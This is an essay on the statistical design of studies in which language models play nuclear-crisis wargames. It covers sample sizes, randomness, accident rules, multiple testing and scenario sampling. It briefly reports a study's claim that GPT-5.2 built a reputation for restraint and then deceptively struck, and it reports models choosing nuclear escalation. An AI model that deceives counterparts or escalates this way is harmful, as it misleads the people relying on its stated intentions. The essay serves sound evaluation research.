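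A larger problem is that every model kept the same role in all 20 games, which Mehmetcik calls the study's primary limitation. Llama-4 always played the counterpart of Greece, and Gemini always played that of the United States. Llama-4 may become harsher in Turkish, or any model might when it speaks for Greece, because of how Turkish texts tend to portray that country. Mehmetcik tried to separate the effects of model and role by predicting how each role alone would shift the ratings. The ratings for three of the six models did not shift as predicted, which suggests that role cannot explain the whole pattern. However, those for Llama-4 and Gemini did, so the test does little to show whether the model or the role caused their shifts.

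More games with the same role assignments would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of model and role. The remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means giving each model every role equally often. With six models and six roles, each model could play every role twice in 12 games per language.

The six models also influence each other. All six switch to Turkish at once, so Gemini's softer tone may partly be a response to the other five models' output. Averaging by game removes the dependence between a model's own turns, but the result still describes only how Gemini behaves when playing with these five models.

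### Where the randomness comes from

Two runs of the same set-up can differ for several reasons, and a single seed rarely controls all of them.

| Source of randomness | Example | What holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice of words | It orders a blockade in one run and a protest in the next | A seed for the model's own sampling |
| Chance events in the rules | An accident makes a move more severe | A seed for the game's program |
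| Roles and turn order | One model plays the aggressor, or speaks first | A schedule fixed before the first game |
| The provider's hardware | A busy server rounds numbers differently | Software whose results do not depend on load |

Mehmetcik's seed, for instance, fixes only the order in which the parties speak. It does not control the models' text, which was sampled on remote servers at a temperature of 0.7. A rerun with the same seed will therefore have the same speaking order but different speeches, although the paper says that the logged seed allows others to reproduce the simulation deterministically.

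Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but when Mehmetcik tried it in a pilot, several models began to repeat themselves. It also does not guarantee identical output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

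The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A provider's server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a word's score, which is enough to change which word comes first when two are almost tied.

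Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of additions stays the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 short responses rose from 26 seconds to 42. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can trade speed for identical answers, but those who rent a model from a provider generally have to accept the provider's software.

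Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical runs, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities that the program compares them with. Suppose the program picks "blockade" if the draw is below 0.7001 and "protest" otherwise. If the seed always produces a draw of 0.7000, the model orders a blockade. But if rounding moves the boundary to 0.6999, the same draw produces a protest, which can change every later turn of the wargame.

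Researchers should save complete transcripts, since they may be unable to regenerate a game from its seed. They should also be wary of counting repeated games at temperature zero as separate observations. These games may be nearly identical, and the differences between them reflect the server's workload more than the range of things the model might do.

### What more seeds can and cannot reveal

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, examined the effect of seeds earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times with the same settings, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed so much that they looked like results from two different algorithms. Researchers who tried only a few seeds could therefore mistake chance variation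 for an improvement in the algorithm.

In that field a new seed usually means a newly trained program. In a wargame the model is already trained, so a new seed only produces another game from it. Extra seeds are therefore less informative here, but they do show how widely results vary within one set-up, including how often a rare event such as a nuclear strike occurs and whether the average combines two very different kinds of game.

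Extra random seeds provide no information about other models, scenarios or wordings. Elbaum and Panter, for example, more than halved Mistral's escalation score by changing about 50 words of the prompt, and they could not have predicted that drop by running more seeds with the original prompt.

Seeds can also help locate the point where games diverge. Rivera and colleagues propose pausing a game just before an escalatory action and rerunning it from there many times. If 45 of 50 continuations lead to an attack, the situation at that point made an attack likely, whereas only two would suggest that the original attack was a chance outcome. The 50 continuations share everything that happened before the pause, so they give a precise measurement of one situation. They count as only one game in a claim about whole games, because a different opening might never have led to that situation.

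### Giving both conditions the same accidents

In Payne's games, one random draw can matter a lot, because an accident can raise a nuclear action by one to three steps. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%). The chance of an accident is 5, 10 or 15%, depending on whether the risk of miscalculation is assessed as low, medium or high. The players assess this risk each turn. If the program uses their assessments, a model that tends to describe crises as dangerous will also have more accidents.

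Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents of this kind. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, one step below the top of the ladder, so an accident of any size would have led to all-out war. In the other it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below the top, so only the largest accident would have. If the three sizes are equally likely, the chance of all-out war was 5–15% in the first game and about 2–5% in the second. If GPT-5.2 had made the same two choices with new random draws, there would have been an 81–93% chance that neither led to all-out war.

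Payne's figures include these accidents, which makes GPT-5.2 look like the most extreme of the three models. It reached all-out war in 14% of its games, compared with 7% for Gemini and none for Claude. If we count only the actions the models chose, Gemini is the only one that reached all-out war. Payne explains this clearly in the text, but several footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war.

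The accidents can also distort measures of honesty. On the last turn of the second of these wars, GPT-5.2 announced an action of 725 and chose 725, but the accident rule raised it to 1000. The paper's record of that turn lists 725 as the announced action and 1000 as the actual one, and Payne presents the war as the climax of a deception in which GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then struck.

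Such draws can create a false difference between two conditions. Suppose that Norland's president issues a final nuclear warning on turn nine in both the deadline game and the control game, which has no deadline. An accident then leads to all-out war if the program draws a number below 0.10. The program draws 0.04 in the deadline game and 0.62 in the control game, so only the deadline game ends in all-out war, although the model made the same choice in both. If both games use the draw of 0.04, both end in war and the false difference disappears.

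The gain follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. If *D* and *C* are the escalation scores of a deadline game and a control game, then

Var(*D* − *C*) = Var(*D*) + Var(*C*) − 2 Cov(*D*, *C*).

Suppose each score has a variance of 100, 40 of which comes from accidents, and accidents have the same effect in both conditions. With separate draws, the covariance is zero and the difference between the scores has a variance of 200. With shared draws, the covariance is 40 and the variance of the difference falls to 120. Researchers using separate draws would need 67% more games for the same precision (200 / 120 ≈ 1.67).

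For a deadline game and its control game to share the same accidents, researchers should write out the random draws before the games begin, with one for every player on every turn. Suppose a program instead generates a number only when someone takes a nuclear action. If the deadline game has a nuclear action on turn three and the control game does not, the deadline game uses up a number and all its later accidents differ from those in the control game. The analysis must also compare each deadline game with its own partner, and each pair counts as one observation of the difference. Mehmetcik's seeds depend only on the game's number and the round, so if both languages number their games in the same way, the English and Turkish games already form pairs with the same speaking order. However, the significance test treats them as unrelated.

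Shared draws don't reduce the randomness in the model's words, and they help less as two games diverge. If the president in the control game sticks to conventional forces on turn nine, a draw of 0.04 has no effect in that game. The resulting difference between the games is partly real, because the president in the deadline game made a choice that exposed Norland to an accident.

The record of each turn should list the announced action, the chosen action, the accident draw and the resulting action separately. The chosen action measures how a model behaves, while the resulting action measures how dangerous a crisis becomes when accidents can happen. Payne's program stores 90 items of data per turn, including accidents, so a reanalysis could separate chosen from resulting actions in every turn.

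Separate records do not remove the effect of an accident on later turns. The opponent sees only the raised action, may later treat it as a betrayal, and may choose a harsher reply than it otherwise would. The model does choose that reply, but in response to an action the other player did not choose.

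## How many games does a claim need?

A single game in which a model orders a nuclear strike proves that it can. Showing that it almost never does takes hundreds of games, and measuring a small effect of a deadline can take thousands. The number of games needed depends on the claim, so researchers can calculate it before running them. The standard formulas assume that games are independent; if they are not, researchers need to multiply the result by the design effect.

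### Estimating a rate

At least one player reached the nuclear-use level in 20 of Payne's 21 games. A second tournament with the same models and scenarios would probably give a somewhat different share. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the underlying rate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain that rate in 95% of repeated studies.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method excludes any true rate that would make the observed count too surprising. If the true rate were 76%, 20 or more of 21 games would turn nuclear only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.9%, 20 or fewer would be equally rare. The interval therefore runs from 76% to 99.9%. Nuclear use was clearly the usual outcome for these models and scenarios, but the true rate could be well below 95%.

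The textbook formula for a proportion *p* in *n* games is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Payne's games, the textbook formula gives an interval of 86% to 104%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Twenty-one games are too few for that, especially when the rate is close to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested such formulas on simulated data with known true rates in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). Even with 100 observations, the textbook "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

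They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval uses the spread expected at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. A Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then updates on the data. Both give about 77% to 99% for Payne's games. The exact interval is slightly wider because it is conservative.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, but for question-and-answer tests, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. This advice therefore conflicts less with the findings of Bowyer and colleagues than it seems to. Wargame studies with 10 to 30 games per condition are well within the range where Bowyer and colleagues found these standard errors unreliable.

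The formula is still useful for planning. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 games. To get within 5 points, they need about 384, because halving the margin takes four times as many games.

### Ruling out a rare event

GPT-4 played ten games in each of Rivera and colleagues' three scenarios and never took a nuclear action. Their results table gives the rate as 0.00 ± 0.00%. The interval has no width because a bootstrap resamples the observed games, and resampling ten zeros always gives ten zeros. But ten games cannot establish that the rate is exactly zero. If GPT-4 used nuclear weapons in 5% of games, there would still be a 60% chance of seeing no nuclear use in ten games (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

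If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* games without a strike is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30.

| Games without a strike | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the neutral scenario, then, GPT-4 might use nuclear weapons in up to a quarter of games. Pooling the 30 games lowers the limit to 9.5%, but only for the average across the three scenarios, so the rate in any one of them could be higher. The same limits apply to Claude 2.0, which also launched no strikes. Both models were clearly more restrained than GPT-4-Base, which launched about 20 strikes per game. Showing that either GPT-4 or Claude 2.0 launches strikes in fewer than 1% of games would take about 300 games without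 a strike.

Payne describes Claude Sonnet 4 as having a "bright red line" against all-out nuclear war, because it never went that far in the 14 times it played a side. Its true rate could still be as high as 19%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once in 14, so the counts alone do not show that the two models differ. Claude wrote that threatening to destroy cities showed resolve without using strategic weapons. This is some separate support for a red line, although a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

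### Comparing two rates

In the invented dispute between Norland and Sudmark, shooting broke out in 14 of 20 games with a deadline and 6 of 20 without one. If the true rate were 50% in both conditions, the gap between two sets of 20 games would stay within 31 points about 95% of the time. The observed gap of 40 points is therefore hard to explain by chance. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 60 points.

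To plan such a comparison, researchers choose three things in advance. One is the smallest difference they want to detect. Another is the significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The last is the *statistical power*, usually 80%, which is the chance of detecting the chosen difference if it exists. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of games needed in each condition is about

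*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| Rates to tell apart | Games per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55–60 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The size of the difference matters most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of games needed. A rise from 1% to 2% may be important in a study of nuclear war, but detecting it takes about 40 times as many games as detecting a rise from 50% to 75%. A measure that is already near its ceiling causes a similar problem. In a game like Payne's, where about 95% of plays turn nuclear, researchers would need hundreds of games to show that a safeguard lowers the rate to 90%. They could measure a less common outcome instead, such as a strategic nuclear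 threat, if the safeguard is likely to have a larger effect on it.

With ten games per condition, a study can detect only very large differences. If an event never happens in one condition, it must happen in at least five of the ten games in the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If it happens in two games in one condition, it must happen in at least eight in the other. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) still uses groups of ten to look for regional bias, with 30 games per model split evenly across three conflict regions. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a game includes an unlawful strike, comparing two regions for one model could miss a bias of 30 or 40 percentage points.

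Touchent's language experiment used 30 runs per combination. That was enough to detect the difference between Claude Sonnet's nuclear launch rates in English (40%) and Japanese (0%), but far too few to detect the difference between Gemini Flash 3's rates in the two languages (85% and 79%). Detecting a real difference that small would take about 640 runs per language.

### Comparing average escalation scores

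For average scores, the number of games depends on how much the score varies from game to game. If σ is the standard deviation between games and δ is the difference to detect, then

*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

Rivera and colleagues do not give σ, but it can be calculated from their published intervals, assuming that they resampled whole games. For GPT-4 in the neutral scenario, an interval of ± 2.20 over ten games gives σ = 2.20 × √10 / 1.96 ≈ 3.5. With that spread, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 8 games per condition, 2 points about 50, and 1 point about 200. These game counts are slightly low, because a bootstrap of ten games tends to understate the uncertainty. A standard interval based on Student's *t* distribution would be about a fifth wider.

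The same calculation applies to their tests of prompt wording, in which none of the seven changes significantly affected a mean score. They took this as a sign of "some robustness" to the wording, but with ten games per version, the tests could reliably detect only large differences in mean scores.

| Model | Mean score | Spread between games | Smallest change detectable with ten games per version |
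|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 3.5 | 4.4 (45% of the mean) |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 4.7 | 5.9 (28%) |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 2.6 | 3.3 (69%) |

If a new wording had raised GPT-4's score by 2 points, or about 20%, the test would have detected the change only about one time in four. The results do suggest that none of the seven changes had a very large effect. To show that the wording hardly matters, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, then play enough games for the whole confidence interval of the difference to lie within that limit.

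Elbaum and Panter's best prompt cut the escalation score by more than half, and ten games per version are enough to detect a fall that large. Their summary of escalation research lowered the score by 8%, or about half a point. Detecting that change would take about 760 games per version if Mistral's scores vary as much as GPT-4's.

Lowering the temperature can reduce the spread, and thus the number of games needed, but it also cut Mistral's average score by nearly half, so the less noisy games measured different behaviour. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose because it can bias the results. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between a third and 100% from question to question, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, which is right on three-quarters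 of the questions, so the average rises to 75%. In a wargame, a model that launches a strike in 30% of games at its normal temperature might never launch one at temperature zero.

### Did deadlines change GPT-5.2's results?

In Payne's best-known contrast, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models but six of its eight games with a deadline. Fisher's exact test gives the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this extreme if deadlines made no difference. In that case, the six wins could have fallen in any six of the 12 games, which gives 924 equally likely combinations. In 28 of them, or 3%, all six wins are in the deadline games. The opposite extreme, in which GPT-5.2 wins all four open-ended games, is equally unlikely. Adding the two gives a p-value of 0.06.

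This narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and one game could have changed the conclusion. One more win with a deadline would have lowered the p-value to 0.01, while one win without a deadline would have raised it to 0.22.

Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison. For these games, that comparison gives a 99% probability that GPT-5.2's true win rate is higher in the deadline games. The size of the difference is much less certain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 85 percentage points.

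Claude's results appear to confirm the pattern in reverse. It won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six deadline games, and the p-value is again 0.06. However, six of these twelve games were against GPT-5.2, so they count in both models' results. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline. With only three games of each kind, even a complete reversal has a p-value of 0.10, so this comparison could not have reached 0.05. Gemini won one of four open-ended games and three of eight with a deadline, which is no evidence of a change.

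The opponents differed as well. GPT-5.2 faced Claude in three of its four open-ended games but only three of its eight deadline games. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so even a tiny p-value would not show that the deadline caused the difference.

The evidence on nuclear use is stronger. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use level in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight deadline games (p = 0.003). Two of the six appearances come from a single game it played against itself. Counting that game once raises the p-value to 0.007, and leaving it out raises it to 0.02. So GPT-5.2 very probably used nuclear weapons more readily in the deadline scenarios than in the open-ended ones, whatever the reason.

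Payne acknowledges that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding. In the study's defence, many of its most important results concern what models can do. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons after appearing restrained in other scenarios. Neither result needs a large sample, because one game is enough to refute the claim that a model would never do something. A safety tester looking for dangerous behaviour can therefore learn a lot from a few games.

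That defence does not extend to claims about tendencies. Payne writes that the models' willingness to use nuclear weapons "diverged dramatically", but the difference between even the two furthest apart, Claude (12 of 14 games) and GPT-5.2 (9 of 14), has a p-value of 0.38. He also describes a "modest but consistent advantage" for the aggressor, which won 10 of the 18 games between different models. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 31% to 78%, so being the aggressor could also be a disadvantage. If the true rate were 56%, reliably distinguishing it from 50% would take more than 600 games.

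### Testing many things at once

A 5% significance level allows one false alarm in every 20 tests where there is no real effect. With *k* independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

Payne lists three central research questions and about ten others, on matters from deception to whether models learn during a game. With 13 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 49% if there are no real effects. Many of the questions involve several measures, three models and two kinds of scenario, so a few striking contrasts would appear in the results even if the models were identical.

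The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Comparing open-ended and deadline games for each of the three models on five measures (the win rate and the four nuclear thresholds that Payne reports) takes 15 tests, so the significance level falls from 0.05 to 0.0033. GPT-5.2's change in nuclear use is significant at that level if the two sides of the self-play game count separately, but not if the game counts once. The change in its win rate is not significant either way. The correction is stricter than necessary because the measures overlap. For example, a player who makes a strategic nuclear threat has also passed the lower nuclear thresholds.

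When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals, they found one significant effect, a drop in GPT-3.5's share of violent and nuclear actions. Multiple testing also weakens this finding, because seven prompt changes and three models allow 21 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. It is worth a follow-up with more games, but it is weak evidence that goals drive escalation.

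The number of comparisons grows quickly in larger studies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) estimates the preferences of eight models in six roles, which makes 48 combinations, each with 95% confidence intervals. Eight models form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in every role on one measure would take 168 tests. If all the models were the same, about eight of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

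Researchers can avoid most of this by naming one main comparison before the first game, such as the share of games with nuclear use when players face a deadline and when they don't. They can test it at the full 5% level and report everything else as exploratory. They can then make an exploratory finding the main comparison in a new set of games, which is rarely expensive when the players are models.

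### Deciding when to stop

When games are easy to run, researchers may be tempted to keep adding them until a result is significant. For example, a researcher plays ten games per condition, finds a p-value of 0.09, and plays ten more. Each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. If there is no real difference and the researcher tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. With no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is practically certain eventually.

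The simple solution is to fix the number of games in advance and test once. Researchers who want to be able to stop early can test several times, using a stricter significance threshold each time. For five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Stopping because the money has run out does not raise that rate, provided that the results so far did not influence the decision.

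Stopping at a dramatic event distorts an estimate even without a significance test. Suppose a model launches a nuclear strike in 5% of games, and researchers play until the first strike, then report one strike in however many games they played. The result could be one in 40 or one in two. The average of these reported rates is about 16%, or about three times the true rate. Published studies would therefore exaggerate the danger on average, even if each reported its games accurately.

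### When the sample is very large

With enough games, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If shooting breaks out in 50.0% of 100,000 games with a deadline and 49.5% of 100,000 without one, the p-value is about 0.03. Chance does not easily explain that difference, but half a percentage point would hardly matter to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

The combinations in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* have at least 1,613 observations each. If these were independent, a difference between 50% and 53.5% on a yes-or-no measure would be statistically significant. With samples this large, the estimated difference and its confidence interval are much more informative than the p-value. Researchers should say before they start how large a difference would matter, since that is the δ in the formula for the number of games.

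A large sample can also make the effects of accidental differences between conditions statistically significant. Suppose the deadline prompt is two sentences longer than the control prompt, and longer prompts make a model very slightly more cautious. With 20 games per condition, this effect will probably go undetected. With 100,000 games, it can produce a tiny p-value and be mistaken for an effect of the deadline. Running more games reduces the uncertainty due to chance but does not reduce this bias.

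## How many scenarios are needed to generalise?

Extra games of the Norland freighter crisis cannot support a claim about crises in general, because that claim also depends on how much the model's behaviour varies between crises. The scenarios in a study are a sample from a much larger set of crises that the researchers could have written.

Psychologists ran into this problem with lists of words. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs, using 20 nouns, 20 verbs and hundreds of readers. If the nouns happen to be more familiar, nearly every reader will be faster on them, and the result will look solid even though it may not hold for 40 other words. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Treating the words as *fixed* limits the conclusion to those 40, while treating them as *random* means treating them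 as a sample of similar words. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that ignoring one source of variation could, in extreme cases, raise the false-alarm rate to at least ten times the intended level.

Decades later, Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that researchers still seldom accounted for the fact that their materials were only a sample of those they could have used. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the complaint to tasks and research sites, and argues that ignoring such sampling leads psychologists to draw sweeping conclusions that have little connection to their statistics.

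### More scenarios or more runs?

Suppose that a model opens fire in half of all games on average, but that its rate differs between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The between-scenario variance is then 0.20² = 0.04. A yes-or-no outcome with an average of 50% has a total variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.21 for the variation between runs of the same scenario. With *S* scenarios and *R* runs of each, the variance of the overall rate is

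0.04/*S* + 0.21/(*S* × *R*).

Adding runs per scenario shrinks only the second term, which comes from variation between runs of the same scenario. Three scenarios with 100 runs each give a standard error of √(0.04/3 + 0.21/300) ≈ 0.12, and no number of extra runs can bring it below 0.115. Thirty scenarios with one run each give √(0.04/30 + 0.21/30) ≈ 0.09 with a tenth of the games.

The margins of error differ by more than the standard errors do, because researchers must estimate the between-scenario variance from the data and three scenarios give a very poor estimate. To allow for this, the margin of error based on Student's *t* distribution is 4.3 times the standard error for three scenarios but only 2.0 times for 30.

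| Scenarios | Runs of each | Games | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.20 | Impossible to estimate |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.12 | ± 51 points |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.07 | ± 16 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.05 | ± 9 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.03 | ± 6 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.09 | ± 19 points |

A general rate estimated from three scenarios, as in Rivera and colleagues' study, or seven, as in Payne's, is very uncertain however many games the researchers run. A single scenario, such as the one Elbaum and Panter used, gives no information about the variation between scenarios.

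Treating the scenarios as fixed hides this uncertainty. Suppose researchers compare three scenarios that have a deadline with three different ones that don't, and play each 100 times. Even if deadlines have no effect, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.17 because the scenarios differ in other ways. A test that treats the 600 games as independent gives a standard error of 0.04, so it would find a "significant" effect of deadlines about 63% of the time instead of 5%. Payne's deadline comparison has the same form, with four scenarios against three, but far fewer games of each.

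One run per scenario is the best use of a fixed number of games, but scenarios cost more than games do. Someone has to write each one, check it and perhaps translate it. If a new scenario costs as much as *c* extra games, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is

*R* = √(*c* × 0.21/0.04).

If a scenario costs as much as 20 games, this gives about ten runs per scenario. Estimating the overall rate to within 10 percentage points then takes about 24 scenarios, and to within 5 points about 94. If the rate varied twice as much between scenarios, both numbers would rise considerably.

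Researchers can estimate the between-scenario variance from a pilot study only if they run each scenario at least twice. Chance variation within scenarios adds to the variance of the observed rates, so researchers have to subtract it. With ten runs each, the scenario rates in this example would have a variance of about 0.061, of which 0.021 is due to chance. Repeated runs also matter for studying a particular crisis, because running each of 30 scenarios once gives a reasonable estimate of the average but very little information about any one scenario.

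### Comparing models on the same scenarios

A comparison between two models is often more precise than either model's own rate, provided that both play the same scenarios. Write the rate of model *m* in scenario *s* as

overall average + model effect + scenario effect + interaction.

The scenario effect is how much more dangerous a scenario is for models in general. It is the same for both models, so it disappears when we subtract one rate from the other. The *interaction* is how far a model departs from what its own average and the scenario's would predict, and it does not cancel. If the interaction has variance *I* for each model, the variance of the difference is

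2*I*/*S* + 2 × 0.21/(*S* × *R*).

The interaction variance replaces the between-scenario variance here. If a fifth of the 0.04 is interaction (*I* = 0.008) and each model plays the same 30 scenarios ten times, the difference has a standard error of 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 if each model had its own 30 scenarios. The same algebra applies to comparisons between conditions. Running the same scenarios with and without a deadline gives a more precise comparison than using two separate sets of scenarios, as long as the deadline's effect is fairly similar in all of them. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, review the designs and statistical models for such data.

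Touchent's language experiment provides evidence on how similar the effects on nuclear launches are across three scenarios. The advised state is losing, level or winning before the last move, depending on the scenario. The table shows the launch rates for the four models that Touchent reports as more restrained in Japanese. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

| English → Japanese | Losing | Level | Winning |
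|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |

Whether Opus launches more often than Haiku depends on the scenario. In English, Opus launched 80 percentage points more often than Haiku when losing but 33 points less often when level. Pooling all 90 English runs of each model gives launch rates of 30% for Opus and 17% for Haiku, with a p-value of about 0.03 from a test of two proportions. But that difference depends almost entirely on the losing scenario, and without it Haiku would have the higher launch rate. If the scenarios are treated as a sample of possible scenarios, the 13-point difference has a standard error of 34 points.

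The effect of Japanese varies just as much across scenarios. A researcher who tested Gemini Pro only in the losing or level scenarios would have found no effect. Sonnet's launch rate fell by 7, 77 and 40 percentage points in the three scenarios. The average drop is 41 points, but with so few scenarios its 95% margin of error is 87 points either way. The drop is beyond reasonable doubt in two of the scenarios, but three are too few to establish an average for crises in general. Touchent chose the scenarios to differ sharply in how much a launch would gain, so a random sample of crises might show less variation.

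Pooling across models can also mislead. Touchent reports that the three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 English runs of the level and winning scenarios, but only 5 times in Japanese. Sonnet made 40 of the 52 English launches and all 5 Japanese ones. Opus never launched in those scenarios in either language.

### What hundreds of scenarios reveal

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on a much broader set of situations. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each describes a problem facing a state and offers two or three answers. In a typical example, one state has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise that state either to accept the existing border or to send forces into the disputed area. The researchers turned the 400 scenarios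 into 66,473 questions by putting different countries into the same texts.

The researchers analysed the 66,473 questions by scenario. Most scenarios appeared fewer than 100 times, but a few that fitted many pairs of countries appeared more than 1,500 times, so the researchers calculated a rate for each scenario and averaged the rates with equal weight. They resampled whole scenarios to get confidence intervals. Only escalation then showed statistically significant differences between models, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommending force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' averages also differed in the intervention scenarios, but each model's answers varied so much between scenarios that the differences could be due to which scenarios the experts wrote.

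Jensen and colleagues also built a nuclear benchmark, which is more useful for planning because its published intervals let readers estimate how much results vary between scenarios. Eight models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers, but the prompts come from only 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation. In one test, the researchers added sentences to the escalation scenarios saying that the state's survival was at risk and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2's rate of choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose from 12.8% to 17.0%, an increase of 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.9).

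If GPT-5.2's 9,860 answers to each version had been independent, the standard error of that increase would have been about 0.5 points. Resampling scenarios gives 1.3. Multiplying 1.3 by √76 gives a standard deviation between scenarios of about 11.5 points, nearly three times the average effect. This includes some chance variation between runs, but the added sentences probably made a large difference in some scenarios and little or none in others. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average increase of 4.2 points at the 5% level, a new study would need about 60 scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.2's increase was larger (8.3 points) and more consistent, so about a dozen would be enough for that model.

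Changing the country had a bigger effect than adding the sentences. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear share was 31% when North Korea was the state seeking advice and 10% when it was the United States. The shares were 55% and 13% for GLM-4.7, and 14% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may reflect good advice. Either way, a study whose crises all involve one country could give a misleading figure for the others.

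Variation between runs was also large. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The benchmark therefore needed repeated runs as well as many scenarios, although repeated runs alone would not have supported a general claim.

Results on escalation also did not carry over to other nuclear questions. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, 10 on arms control, 5 on non-proliferation and none on proliferation, where nearly every answer was against building a bomb. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of choosing not to escalate, but it rejected cooperation on arms control 69% of the time. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which describes the project for a general audience, recommends reporting results for each domain and scenario as well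 as overall averages. It also warns against reading the results as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support.

### Wording and language

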